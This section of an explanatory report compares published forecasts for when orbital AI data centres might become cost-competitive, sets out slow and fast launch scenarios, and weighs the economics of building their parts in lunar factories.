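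### When people expect it

Musk wrote in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. In an interview quoted in Nishball, Myana and Holbrook's *To Boldly Go* (2026), he predicted that within about five years a few hundred gigawatts of AI would go into orbit each year. Nishball and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect orbital costs to match those on Earth only in the late 2030s, though they think some orbital data centres could be viable sooner.

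*The $200/kg Threshold* reports that Google's researchers suggest launch costs could fall below $200 a kilogram in the mid-2030s, but do not claim this would make orbit cheaper overall. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office has also pointed to the mid-2030s. The consultancy BCG thinks orbital data centres could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years, but it estimates that they now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as data centres on Earth and doubts they will ever compete on price. Dier (2026) reports in *Op-Ed* that Rebekah Reed of Harvard's Belfer Center gave the longest estimate, arguing in the Financial Times that orbital data centres may be decades away.

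| Source | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, October 2025 | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI computing | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Musk, early 2026 | A few hundred gigawatts launched a year | About 2031 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | Competitive with Earth, if Starship stays on track | 2029–2031 |
| BCG | Technically feasible at scale, but not cheaper | In 5–10 years |
| Google, in *The $200/kg Threshold* | Launch below $200 a kilogram | Mid-2030s |
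| Nishball and colleagues | Cost parity with Earth | Late 2030s |
| Reed, in Dier | A practical answer to the shortage of computing | Possibly decades |

Apart from Reed's, these estimates fall within about fifteen years. Musk's are the least reliable, since he has a business to promote and often misses the dates he sets. For that reason, Parrack and Moorhouse lengthened his forecast to three to five years. They expect orbit to hold no meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030.

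They also sketch a slow and a fast scenario for the growth of orbital data centres. In the slow scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse of Starship in mid-2030, and 18 rockets that each fly every six days put about four gigawatts of data centres into orbit during 2031. By then, data centres on Earth might have added 100 gigawatts. In the fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives by 2027, and SpaceX soon makes more than 10,000 launches a year and has up to 100 gigawatts running in orbit by the end of 2030. The slow scenario looks much closer to the present course, since Starship has so far flown about once every three months and current site approvals would cap it at 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

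Some buyers might pay for orbital data centres before they are as cheap as those on Earth. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, says cost parity is unlikely in the near term but strategic value could outweigh the extra expense. An AI model would be harder to steal from a satellite, although an enemy could destroy the satellite more easily. SpaceX could also accept early losses to establish itself while it has the only cheap heavy rocket. Speed is a less convincing reason to build in orbit, because data centres on Earth can also be built quickly. Musk's AI company xAI got its Memphis data centre running in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines.

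Parrack and Moorhouse assumed in their forecast that transformative AI would not arrive. In a footnote to their forum summary, also called *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, they guess that it could speed up the move to orbit, but they also describe how it could cause delay. In an industrial explosion, companies might be in such a rush to grow that they would burn Earth's oil and gas before going to space.

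### A trillion dollars without a factory in space

Orbital data centres could become an enormous business without moving much industry off Earth. Parrack and Moorhouse put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt over five years, or about $7 billion a year. If operators sold computing at cost, about 164 gigawatts would bring in $1.15 trillion a year, or 1% of world output. Musk's few hundred gigawatts a year would pass that mark almost immediately. But this would not be off-world industry, because factories on Earth would have made every panel, chip and radiator, and it would not show that anyone could run a mine or a smelter on the Moon.

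Such a business would be an obvious customer for lunar factories, since solar panels and radiators make up most of a satellite's weight and are simpler to make than chips. But the cheap launches that would make orbital data centres profitable would also remove most of the reason to build their parts on the Moon. At $100 a kilogram, launching the panels and radiators from Earth costs about $2,900 per kilowatt, or 8% of the data centre's five-year cost. A lunar factory that made them as cheaply as a factory on Earth and delivered them to orbit for free could save no more than that 8%. Handmer similarly estimates that a lunar mass driver could save at most 5%.

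That could change, as Handmer argues, if demand exceeded what rockets could carry. SpaceX's application specified 100 gigawatts of new computing a year, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh four million tonnes a year and need about 27,000 Starship flights, nearly three times as many launches as the American government hopes to license in 2035. At Musk's figure for weight per kilowatt, they would need fewer than 7,000. So lighter satellites would postpone the need for lunar factories as well.

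Orbital data centres could help off-world industry most by providing practice at repair. At Turyshev's rate, a one-gigawatt cluster would need about 400,000 robotic maintenance jobs a year, far more practice than anyone has had at maintaining machines in space, and a lunar factory would need the same skills. But Parrack and Moorhouse expect operators to leave broken chips unrepaired and launch new satellites instead. If that turns out to be cheaper, SpaceX could run the largest business in space without developing robots that can make repairs there.
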